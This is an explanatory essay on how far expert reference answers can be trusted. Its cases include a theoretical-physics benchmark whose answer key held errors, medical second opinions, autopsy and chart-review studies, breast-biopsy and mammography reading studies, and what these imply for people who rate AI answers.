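A problem with a single numerical answer avoids most arguments about standards, but someone has to calculate the answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, with solutions, from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers compared AI systems' final answers with those in the specialists' solutions.

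OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and other tools, at first appeared to get several problems wrong. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

The specialists had written the problems themselves, often by adapting calculations from their own recent papers, and had time to check their work. Familiarity may even have made some errors harder to notice. A specialist could create a problem by changing a few details of a published calculation and reusing the old code, which could easily leave in a step that no longer applied. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers do not say what kinds of errors they found.

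The researchers found these errors because a very capable model's answers differed from the key. If both had contained the same mistake, the problem would have counted as solved. Some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. An automated analysis also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number could be correct. Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the alternatives they had seen.

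The better a person or model is at a test, the more likely it is that the answer key is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose three of 50 official answers are wrong. A model that makes one mistake, on a different question, will disagree with the key four times, and the key will be wrong three of those times. A model that makes 25 mistakes, all on other questions, will disagree with the key 28 times, and the key will still be wrong only three times. Marking every disagreement as the model's error is therefore nearly always right for the weaker model but usually wrong for the stronger one, and a developer who trains the stronger model on those marks will be penalising it for correct answers.

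## Clinical second opinions: disagreement and error

Doctors can rarely check a diagnosis against a known correct answer. A patient who doubts a diagnosis usually asks another doctor, and researchers have counted how often the two opinions differ. At the Mayo Clinic, an American academic medical centre, about one in five patients sent there for further assessment left with a distinctly different diagnosis. This figure measures how often the diagnoses differed, though one of the researchers treated it as a rate of misdiagnosis. The first clinicians could have been wrong much less or much more often.

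### How often the second diagnosis differs

In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), Monica Van Such and colleagues used patient records to compare the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the clinic in 2009 and 2010.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the referral diagnosis | 36 | 12.6% |
| Better defined or refined | 188 | 65.7% |
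| Distinctly different | 62 | 21.7% |

The published figure for the last group, 21%, is rounded down. A refined diagnosis is a more precise version of the original diagnosis, such as "rheumatoid arthritis" instead of "arthritis".

Patients can also seek a second opinion themselves. Best Doctors, an American company, ran a national programme that offered employees free second opinions and completed 6,791 in 2011 and 2012. Physicians summarised the patient's full medical records, identified the unresolved questions and sent the case to a specialist. Nurses then judged whether the specialist had confirmed, clarified or changed the first opinion. The specialists confirmed 57% of the diagnoses, clarified 17% and changed 15%, according to *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review. They recommended a change of treatment more often, in 37% of cases. Of the patients who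 answered a survey, 95% were satisfied but only 61% planned to follow the advice.

In one lung cancer study included in the review, 53 of the 91 discrepancies found (58%) could have had a major effect on patients. The study had about 190 patients, so at most 28% of them had such a discrepancy. *Patient-initiated second medical opinions in healthcare*, a summary of the review on an Imperial College London blog, says that discrepancies could have had a major effect "in up to 58% of cases", which is easy to misread as 58% of patients.

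Rates of agreement also vary widely, even within one specialty. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon together reassessed 485 patients who had already seen a surgeon. They agreed with the first diagnosis in 53% of cases. Of 99 patients first diagnosed with a compressed nerve in the neck, they confirmed the diagnosis in 36 and decided that 41 had no spinal problem, most often diagnosing muscle pain instead. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of this literature, cites another study in which first and second diagnoses agreed 96% of the time. The first surgeons may have been much less accurate in one study than in the other, but the studies also differed in their second doctors, patients and definitions of agreement.

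### Why 21% is not an error rate

HospiMedica's *Second Opinions Reveal Extent of Diagnostic Error* quotes James Naessens, who led the Mayo research, as saying that more than one in five referred patients may be "completely [and] incorrectly diagnosed". There are several reasons not to interpret the figure this way.

Referred patients are unusual because primary care clinicians treat most people themselves and refer those who puzzle them. The diagnosis on a referral may therefore be a provisional label from someone who already suspects it is wrong. Suppose a practice sees 1,000 patients and refers 50, and 11 of the 50 return with a different diagnosis. That is 22% of the referrals but only 1.1% of the patients. The practice's error rate could still be higher than 1.1%, because it may have misdiagnosed some of the 950 patients it did not refer, which also worried Naessens.

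The second doctor usually has more information than the first. In the Mayo study, patients whose diagnosis changed completely cost significantly more to assess and treat in the first 30 days than the others. More extensive testing could explain the difference, but so could more serious illness. If a new scan revealed the disease, the changed diagnosis does not show that the specialist reasoned better than the referring clinician.

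*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* shows how researchers can begin to separate these explanations. Two reviewers examined 120 second opinions on cancer, found 13 changes of diagnosis that mattered for treatment, and recorded what information led to each. Nine of these changes involved the three solid cancers in the sample. Rereading the first hospital's scans contributed to five of the nine, while re-examining its tissue samples contributed to none. A changed reading of the same scan is a much fairer comparison between two doctors than a changed diagnosis after a new test.

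The illness may also have changed between the two appointments. Shingles can cause pain for several days before the rash appears. A doctor who sees the patient on Monday may suspect a strained muscle, and one who sees the rash on Thursday will recognise shingles. If the doctors had seen the patient in the opposite order, each would probably have made the other's diagnosis.

Finally, the second doctor can be wrong. It is reasonable to expect specialists to be right more often than not when they overrule a generalist, because they tend to know more about the diseases they treat, but comparing the two diagnoses cannot test this assumption. In *Second Opinions Helpful, But Value In Outcomes Not Yet Proven*, Hardeep Singh, who helped to evaluate the Best Doctors programme, asked which of the two was the real diagnosis and added, "Or maybe both are wrong."

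### What discordance does imply

Discordance still sets a minimum for the number of errors, because at most one of two incompatible diagnoses of the same patient can be right. The 62 Mayo patients with distinctly different diagnoses therefore account for at least 62 wrong diagnoses. The two sets of clinicians made 572 diagnoses (286 each), so their average error rate was at least 62 / 572 = 10.8%. In general, the average error rate of the two sets is at least half the discordance, which gives 10.5% for the published figure of 21%.

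The full relationship is:

average error rate = D/2 + W/2 + S

D is the share of patients whose two diagnoses are incompatible, W is the share whose diagnoses are incompatible and both wrong, and S is the share whose diagnoses agree and are both wrong. Comparing the two opinions measures only D. If W and S are both zero, the average error rate is at its minimum, exactly half of D. The comparison doesn't show how large S is, so the true error rate could be far higher.

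The minimum also applies only to the average of the two groups' error rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that later events showed the specialist to be right about 50 of the 62 patients, the referring clinician about six, and neither about the other six, and that all the remaining diagnoses were correct. The referring clinicians would then have been wrong about 56 patients, or 19.6%, and the specialists about 12, or 4.2%. But if the referring clinicians had been right all 62 times, their error rate would be zero and the specialists' would be 21.7%. That is hard to believe given what people know about specialists, but nothing in the table is evidence against it.

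Even the minimum number of wrong diagnoses assumes that the two diagnoses in each pair can't both be right. Van Such and colleagues classified them as "distinctly different", but two distinctly different diagnoses can both be right. For example, a patient referred for heartburn may also have gallstones. Each such pair lowers the minimum by one.

### What counts as a diagnostic error

Definitions of diagnostic error differ on whether to include wrong diagnoses that a competent doctor would also have made. According to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*, the US National Academy of Medicine counts any failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate the explanation to the patient. *Teamwork and Patient Safety in Intensive Care Units* counts a diagnosis as an error if a later definitive test or finding shows that it was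 missed, wrong or delayed. Other researchers count only missed opportunities, cases in which the information available at the time should have led to the right diagnosis sooner.

The doctor who mistook early shingles for a strained muscle made an error under the definition based on later evidence, but probably did not miss an opportunity. Conversely, a doctor who ignores an alarming symptom has missed an opportunity even if nobody ever finds out what was wrong with the patient.

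#### Follow-up

One way to find errors is to check what happened to patients later. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* looked back from hospital admissions for serious conditions to emergency department visits the same patients had made shortly before. Of 122,289 admissions for stroke, 9.7% followed such a visit. People also go to emergency departments for unrelated reasons, so the researchers subtracted the usual rate of visits, 4.0%, which left 5.7%. This corrects the total but can't identify which of the earlier visits were errors. The method also misses patients who never came back.

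#### Autopsy

An autopsy can reveal a disease that every doctor involved missed, so it can detect errors shared by first and second opinions. Across 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period, a median of 23.5% of autopsies found a major error, meaning a missed diagnosis that involved the main cause of death. A median of 9.0% found a major error that had probably affected the outcome. The rate of major errors ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% across the series. It fell by about a fifth per decade, and the rate of those that had probably affected the outcome fell by about a third.

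These percentages are shares of autopsies, not of all patients or all deaths. American hospitals autopsied 40–60% of the patients who died in the 1970s and now autopsy fewer than 5%, according to *The autopsy is not dead*. Doctors and families are more likely to request an autopsy when the death is puzzling. One set of adjusted estimates for American hospitals around 2000 is that autopsies would find major errors in 24.4% of cases if hospitals autopsied only 5% of deaths, and in 8.4% if they autopsied all of them. But doctors are poor at predicting which autopsies will reveal something unexpected, so many errors probably go undetected in deaths without an autopsy.

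Even autopsies of every patient who died would not show how often doctors detect a disease, because they would leave out the patients who survived. To measure how often doctors recognise heart attacks, for example, researchers also have to count the people who had one and lived. A 2002 review found suitable studies for only five conditions.

Autopsy findings also involve judgment. Pathologists remain uncertain about the main diagnosis in 1–5% of technically adequate autopsies, and someone then has to decide whether a missed disease mattered. *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV* gives the example of a patient whose doctors diagnosed tuberculosis but whose autopsy showed histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. The error belongs in the most serious class if the right treatment could have prolonged the patient's life. Two evaluators made this decision,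 consulting a third when they disagreed. Even when an autopsy identifies the disease, the effect of a treatment the patient never received is a matter of expert opinion.

#### Structured chart review

Most recent estimates of diagnostic error in hospital patients come from clinicians who read the records afterwards and answer a fixed set of questions. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, applied this method to 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Two experienced internists independently read each record in chronological order, to limit the influence of hindsight, and used a 13-item form to decide whether the doctors had missed a diagnostic opportunity. They discussed disagreements with senior colleagues. In total, 52 patients (15%) had at least one error, and 43 of them suffered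 some harm.

| Patients | Standard | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 347 medical inpatients, Switzerland | Chart review, any error | 15% |
| The same patients | Chart review, harmful errors | 12% |
| 675 medical inpatients, one Boston hospital | Chart review, harmful errors | 7% |
| 2,428 patients who died or entered intensive care, 29 US hospitals | Chart review, any error | 23% |
| 122,289 stroke admissions, US | Earlier emergency visits | 5.7% |

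The Boston figure comes from HealthDay's *1 in 14 U.S. Hospital Patients Fall Victim to Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024). Marx and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the Boston and Swiss figures to their broader definition, which did not require a final diagnosis. The 23% applies to patients whose condition had severely worsened, and one of the investigators, quoted by Brigham and Women's Hospital, warned that it does not show how often diagnostic errors occur in hospitals overall.

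The Swiss reviewers agreed about 86% of the patients, mostly that there had been no error. Both independently identified an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed about another 48, and after discussion the team decided that there had been an error in 32 of these. That makes 50 patients with an error, two fewer than the paper's total. Kappa was 0.43, while Gwet's alternative measure of agreement was 0.84 for the same verdicts.

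These counts allow a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If the team's final decisions were right and the two reviewers worked independently with the same detection rate, d, both would catch a share d² of the errors and exactly one would catch 2d(1 − d). The ratio of 18 to 32 then gives a detection rate of 53%, which implies that about 64 patients had an error and that both reviewers missed it in 14 of them. The estimate is crude, partly because some of the disagreements involved a reviewer who was merely unsure. Errors that leave little trace in the records would push the true number higher. Even so, two trained experts who had a good form and knew what happened next probably missed some errors.

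### Expert reviews of hospital deaths

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. The estimate relied on physicians who read patients' records and judged which deaths better care would have prevented. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* checked the studies behind the estimate and found that nobody had formally assessed how reliable those judgments were.

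For a 2001 study in *JAMA*, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked trained physicians to review the records of 111 patients who died at seven veterans' hospitals. The reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable", according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. These figures were similar to those in earlier studies, but the reviewers often disagreed about which deaths were preventable. After allowing for this disagreement, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good condition with optimal care.

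The fall from 6% to 0.5% reflects both the correction for disagreement between reviewers and a stricter criterion, since the second figure counts only patients who would otherwise have lived another three months. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, isolated the effect of disagreement by reanalysing the 383 reviews of the American deaths together with 644 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. The reliability of a single review, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.23 for the American deaths and 0.27 for the British ones. After correction for disagreement, fewer than 1% of deaths in either group were probably or definitely preventable.

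#### How disagreement inflates the estimate

A severe reviewer, or an ordinary one on a severe day, will occasionally call a death preventable when most reviewers would consider it very hard to prevent. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, but because far more deaths are unpreventable than preventable, many more are wrongly called preventable than wrongly called unpreventable. The same thing happens when an unreliable test is used to detect any rare condition.

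A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Of the 383 American reviews, 33 (8.6%) rated the death as probably or definitely preventable. On a bell curve, the top 8.6% begins 1.37 standard deviations above the average. If each single review were replaced by the average of a very large panel, a reliability of 0.23 would make the standard deviation from death to death √0.23 = 0.48 times as large. The same cut-off would then be 1.37 / 0.48 = 2.85 standard deviations above the average, and only 0.2% of deaths would exceed it.

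Judging reliably whether a death was preventable takes more than a few reviewers. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculated that a majority vote among three reviewers can still overestimate the rate of preventable deaths by 50–100%, compared with a reliable measure such as 50 reviewers per case. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that a dependable verdict on a single death requires 12 reviewers.

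#### Objections to the correction

Lucian Leape, a Harvard researcher who had worked on one of the earlier studies, criticized the 2001 analysis in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He pointed out that the patients were elderly veterans, that 6% of 111 deaths is only seven people, and that Hayward and Hofer had not assigned reviewers at random. He added that the uncorrected 6% confirmed the earlier work, since it was close to the 8% in his own study. These are good reasons not to apply the 0.5% to the whole country. Newspapers did so anyway, reporting 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, a total Leape says they calculated themselves.

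Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He says that 59 patients had only one review, but the later reanalysis gives 49, which fits the total of 111. He also suspected that the reviewers wanted to show that the problem was smaller than people said. But they finished their reviews in the late 1990s, and the Institute of Medicine's report appeared only in November 1999, although the research behind it was already known. The British reviews, which were unconnected to that dispute, gave nearly the same result.

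A deeper problem is that the correction treats the average reviewer as the standard. If one reviewer in ten notices a fatal drug interaction and the other nine overlook it, averaging treats the correct observation as noise. This could well happen, because experts who look for contradictions in trial reports often find different ones.

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) provide some evidence against this explanation in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*. A nurse and a physician reviewed the records of all 480 patients who died at an Ottawa hospital in three months, and another physician combined their notes on each death into a summary that listed everything the hospital might have done better. Four other physicians then rated each death from its summary. Because the lapses were already listed, these four only had to judge whether better care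 would have saved the patient, yet the reliability of a single rating was 0.14. (The paper gives 0.68 for the average of four ratings, but the standard formula gives 0.39.) A statistical model put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group, and even for these, a rater had a 50% chance of choosing the lowest range of the scale.

*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* supports the same conclusion. When a hospital committee reviewed the same deaths again, it was fairly consistent in judging whether medical care had harmed the patient, but much less consistent in judging whether the harm was preventable. Most of the disagreement about preventable deaths therefore seems to come from guessing what would have happened under different care, not from overlooking what did happen. Physicians are known to be poor at such guesses and to judge care more harshly when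 they know that it ended badly. Because all the reviewers knew that the patients had died, averaging the judgments of more reviewers would not remove that bias. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest asking reviewers how good the care was instead of counting preventable deaths.

### What a second expert can establish about a first

A second expert can show that the first was wrong by producing evidence that both would accept. One of the Swiss patients had become confused over two weeks, and doctors initially suspected dementia. Several days into the hospital stay, a recording of the patient's brain activity showed signs of epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on an epilepsy drug. The recording and the response to treatment make the new diagnosis convincing, whoever proposed it. Reviewers may still disagree about whether the doctors should have ordered the recording sooner.

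Without such evidence, a second opinion that contradicts the first shows only that at least one of them is wrong. A second opinion that confirms the first is harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether the two doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose each doctor is right about 85% of patients. If their errors are independent, and two wrong diagnoses coincide only one time in five, then a diagnosis they agree on is right 99% of the time. But suppose 10% of patients have a misleading illness that leads both doctors to the same wrong diagnosis, and only their remaining errors are independent. Each doctor is still right 85% of the time, but a diagnosis they agree on is now right only 89% of the time. They also disagree on only about 10% of patients instead of 27%, so a developer or hospital that monitored only how often doctors disagree would think the second pair was better.

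Second opinions are rarely independent, because the second doctor usually knows the first diagnosis and may lean towards it. A better test would have both doctors assess the same patient at the same time, with the same information and without knowing each other's conclusion, and then follow the patient until the correct diagnosis was clear. Radiologists and pathologists can come close to this, because a scan or a slide does not change between readings.

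The text of an AI answer doesn't change either, so two raters can judge exactly the same thing, whereas a patient's disease may progress between two opinions. Suppose a senior lawyer overrules another lawyer's rating on 20% of answers. If each answer is simply right or wrong, one of the two lawyers is mistaken every time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But the developer doesn't know how many of the errors each lawyer made. To find out, the developer could require the senior lawyer to cite the rule that settles each disputed answer, and have someone check a sample of the answers on which both lawyers agreed.

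## Radiology and pathology tests with a known or agreed answer

Researchers can give the same scan or slide to many experts and compare their answers with a biopsy result or a panel's diagnosis. In these tests, detection depended heavily on what readers expected to find. Radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers during routine screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when half of the images contained one. A second reader helps, but much less with images that most readers misread in the same way.

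### 115 pathologists and 240 biopsies

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested 115 pathologists from eight American states. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240, one slide per biopsy, which gave 6,900 diagnoses. Three specialists had already diagnosed every slide independently, then settled their differences in meetings.

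The diagnoses fell into four categories. Between benign tissue and invasive cancer lie atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 75.3% of the readings, but the rate varied greatly between categories:

| Panel's diagnosis | Called benign | Called atypia | Called DCIS | Called invasive |
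|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Atypia | 35% | 48% | 17% | under 1% |
| DCIS | 6% | 7% | 84% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | under 1% | 0% | 3% | 96% |

Pathologists would agree with the panel more often in ordinary practice than the overall figure suggests, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but only 4–10% of real biopsies. Suppose that 60% of biopsies are benign, 7% atypia, 8% DCIS and 25% invasive. The shares for atypia and invasive cancer are realistic, and the other two are guesses. With the same error rates as in the test, pathologists would agree with the panel on 86% of biopsies. But only about a third of their atypia diagnoses would match the panel's, because benign slides far outnumber those with atypia.

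### Why the middle category is hardest

An editorial quoted in CLP's *Study Examines Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsies* describes breast disease as "a biological continuum from normal to invasive cancer", but doctors need separate categories to choose a treatment. A slide in the middle of the continuum can be judged too serious or not serious enough, while a slide at either end can be misjudged in only one direction.

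Suppose pathologists place slides on a scale of severity, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a benign slide lies 0.65 below the border with atypia, 74% of pathologists will call it benign. If atypia covers a band 1.3 wide, a slide in the middle of the band is 0.65 from each border, but only 48% of equally skilled pathologists will call it atypia.

DCIS also falls between two other diagnoses, yet the pathologists agreed with the panel on 84% of DCIS slides, so falling between two diagnoses can't fully explain the lower agreement on atypia. Atypia is probably also a narrower category, with fewer slides that are clearly distinct from the diagnoses on either side.

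When the pathologists disagreed with the panel about atypia, they were twice as likely to choose a milder diagnosis as a more serious one. They may have overlooked the abnormal cells, or seen them and judged the abnormality too slight to count as atypia. Elmore and colleagues gave them no definitions, so an unknown part of the 52% disagreement is about what standard to apply, as it was among the mathematicians who judged an incomplete proof.

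The pathologists had some idea of which diagnoses were doubtful. They disagreed with the panel on 37% of the readings for which they wanted a second opinion, but also on 18% of those for which they didn't.

### How far the panel counts as truth

The three specialists initially agreed on 75% of the slides. Their separate diagnoses matched the panel's final one 90.3% of the time overall and 80% for atypia. These two match rates are slightly inflated, because each specialist had a say in the final diagnosis.

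One slide contained a tiny area of invasive cancer that two of the three specialists at first missed. The panel confirmed the cancer at a meeting. A majority vote before the meeting would have recorded the wrong answer, and the pathologists who spotted the cancer would have been marked wrong.

Patients' later health is an imperfect standard too, because doctors treat or monitor women according to the diagnosis, which changes what happens to them. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict outcomes any better than the participants' do. When they replaced the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common one on 17 disputed slides, the results changed little, so the findings don't depend on a few unusual decisions by the panel. But the most common diagnosis can also be wrong, so this check doesn't show that the panel's diagnoses were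 biologically correct.

The panel is a good reference standard for invasive cancer, because almost all pathologists agree on the diagnosis and those who disagree can settle it by pointing to the cells. For atypia, the 48% is better understood as agreement with respected specialists than as accuracy.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used a firmer standard for the correct answer. They chose 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) of women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 of women who stayed cancer-free for at least two years. Some of the cancers were hard to see, because the set included earlier mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal.

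Over nine months, the researchers slipped the 100 cases, under invented names, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Each case went to one radiologist. Adding the cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

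| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So every case showed signs of cancer that a specialist could see.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues plausibly argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But a false alarm in the clinic also means calling a healthy woman back for tests, whereas one in the laboratory has no consequences. A radiologist could reasonably report more doubtful images in the laboratory even if cancer were equally rare in both settings.

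### Why people miss what they rarely meet

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect: people who rarely meet a target raise their threshold for reporting it. They may also stop searching sooner. To separate a change of threshold from a change in ability, researchers use a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader who only becomes more cautious will report fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, but their d′ will not change.

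Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and luggage. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in threshold, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was very consistent.

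The mammography results fit this pattern only partly. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had changed, cutting misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false alarms from 20% to about 42%, but they rose only to 27%. The clinic's false-alarm rate comes from only 50 readings, so the mismatch could be largely due to chance. If it isn't, something else about the laboratory must have helped the radiologists, and prevalence explains less of the gap than it first appears to.

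If all mistakes are equally bad, it makes sense to use a higher threshold when cancer is rare. When half the images contain cancer, a reader with a d′ of 1.8 who sets the threshold to make as few mistakes as possible will catch 82% of the cancers and wrongly flag 18% of the healthy images. When 1% contain cancer, the same reader will catch only 5% of the cancers, because a lower threshold would add more false alarms than correct detections. Radiologists don't raise their threshold nearly that much, since they know that a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test.

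#### The role of feedback

The shift in threshold was larger when experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested this with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, who picked out abnormal white blood cells that often indicate blood cancer. Reducing the share of these cells from 50% to 20% made the professionals more reluctant to report them when they got feedback, but did not measurably change their threshold when they didn't. Novices showed the same pattern, with a larger shift.

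Feedback probably matters because it shows people how rare the targets are. The radiologists in the clinic had no instant feedback, but they knew from years of work that few mammograms show cancer. A rater who expects correct answers from an AI model could likewise become less likely to report a mistake.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged, without feedback, whether research proposals were unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, people counted more of the ambiguous ones as unethical. This happens most reliably when the category is vague and people don't know how common it is. As a model improves, raters looking for "unhelpful" answers might therefore grow stricter, while those looking for factual errors might grow more lenient.

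### Faults nobody is looking for

Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists notice something they are not looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. The radiologists were much better at finding nodules than 25 people without medical training, none of whom noticed the gorilla either.

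Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something fully visible because attention is on another task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this and similar experiments and found many of them less clear than they seemed. Even in the gorilla study, the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions about what people had noticed but did not say exactly which answers counted as noticing the gorilla.

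Testing whether radiologists notice a second disease is more useful than testing whether they notice a gorilla, which they don't need to find in practice. Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. Some may have seen the mass and not mentioned it, since their task was to click on nodules, but the mass could have been far more important to the patient than the nodules.

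Expertise may not protect against such misses. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They think this is because experts have learned to ignore details that don't help them match prints.

Telling people what to look for can greatly improve detection. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading detected the lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 92% of the patients. The comparison did not measure false alarms, which such an instruction would probably increase.

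### Second opinions on biopsies

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the 6,900 biopsy readings to simulate second opinions. If two pathologists agreed about a slide, their diagnosis stood. If not, a third decided, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis counted. The researchers ran through every possible ordered trio of pathologists for every slide, more than five million in total. Five of the results show the range:

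| Slides that received a second opinion | Diagnoses that differed from the panel's |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only those first called invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wanted one or a policy required it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, using only pathologists with many breast cases | 14.3% |

Pathologists who saw at least ten breast cases a week differed from the panel on 21.5% of slides when working alone. Getting second opinions from average pathologists was therefore more effective than choosing an experienced one, and doing both was best.

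About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the simulation, this was the only strategy without a clear benefit. Pathologists already agree about most invasive cancers, and a second opinion sought only after a cancer diagnosis can't catch a cancer the first pathologist missed. It can still spare a patient unnecessary treatment, which may justify the policy.

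Second opinions helped least where readers made the same mistakes. If every slide had been equally difficult and the pathologists' errors independent, at most 15.3% of the final diagnoses would have differed from the panel's. The actual figure was 18.1%. For atypia, the share of diagnoses that differed from the panel's fell from 52% but stayed above 34% under every strategy. When most pathologists disagree with the panel about a slide, adding readers makes the majority more likely to disagree with it. If 60% of pathologists call such a slide benign, at least two of three will call it benign 65% of the time.

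The simulation may also overstate the benefit of real second opinions, because its readers never knew one another's diagnoses. Only about half of the pathologists reported that they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask a colleague. But real pathologists can examine more slides and order further tests, which could settle some cases that were doubtful in the simulation.

### Two radiologists, or one with AI

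In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. The software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

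The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
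| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI-supported method also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the method would not lead to many more interval cancers. AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence, because the 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

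The improvement in the detection rate is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other group, while about 82 and 93 cancers, respectively, appeared between screenings. The AI group therefore had roughly 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Most of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding a cancer one round earlier can be valuable, but there is no benefit in finding one that would never have caused harm.

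### What two readers still miss

Under standard double reading, about a quarter of the cancers in the MASAI trial appeared between screenings. Not all of these were reading errors. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* divides such cancers into those that radiologists overlooked on the earlier mammogram, those that showed only slight, nonspecific signs on it, and those that showed no signs, which additional readers could not have found.

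*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, reports that 30–50% of cancers diagnosed late were already visible on the previous mammogram. That range depends partly on hindsight, since a radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared spots early signs there more easily. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers vary from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers knew about the later diagnosis.

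A second reader is most useful when the first overlooked something by chance. A second radiologist in the clinic might have missed even the seven cancers that all six radiologists found in the laboratory, because that radiologist would also have expected almost every mammogram to be normal. Evans and colleagues had only one clinical reading of each case, so their experiment can't show how often two radiologists would have missed the same cancer.

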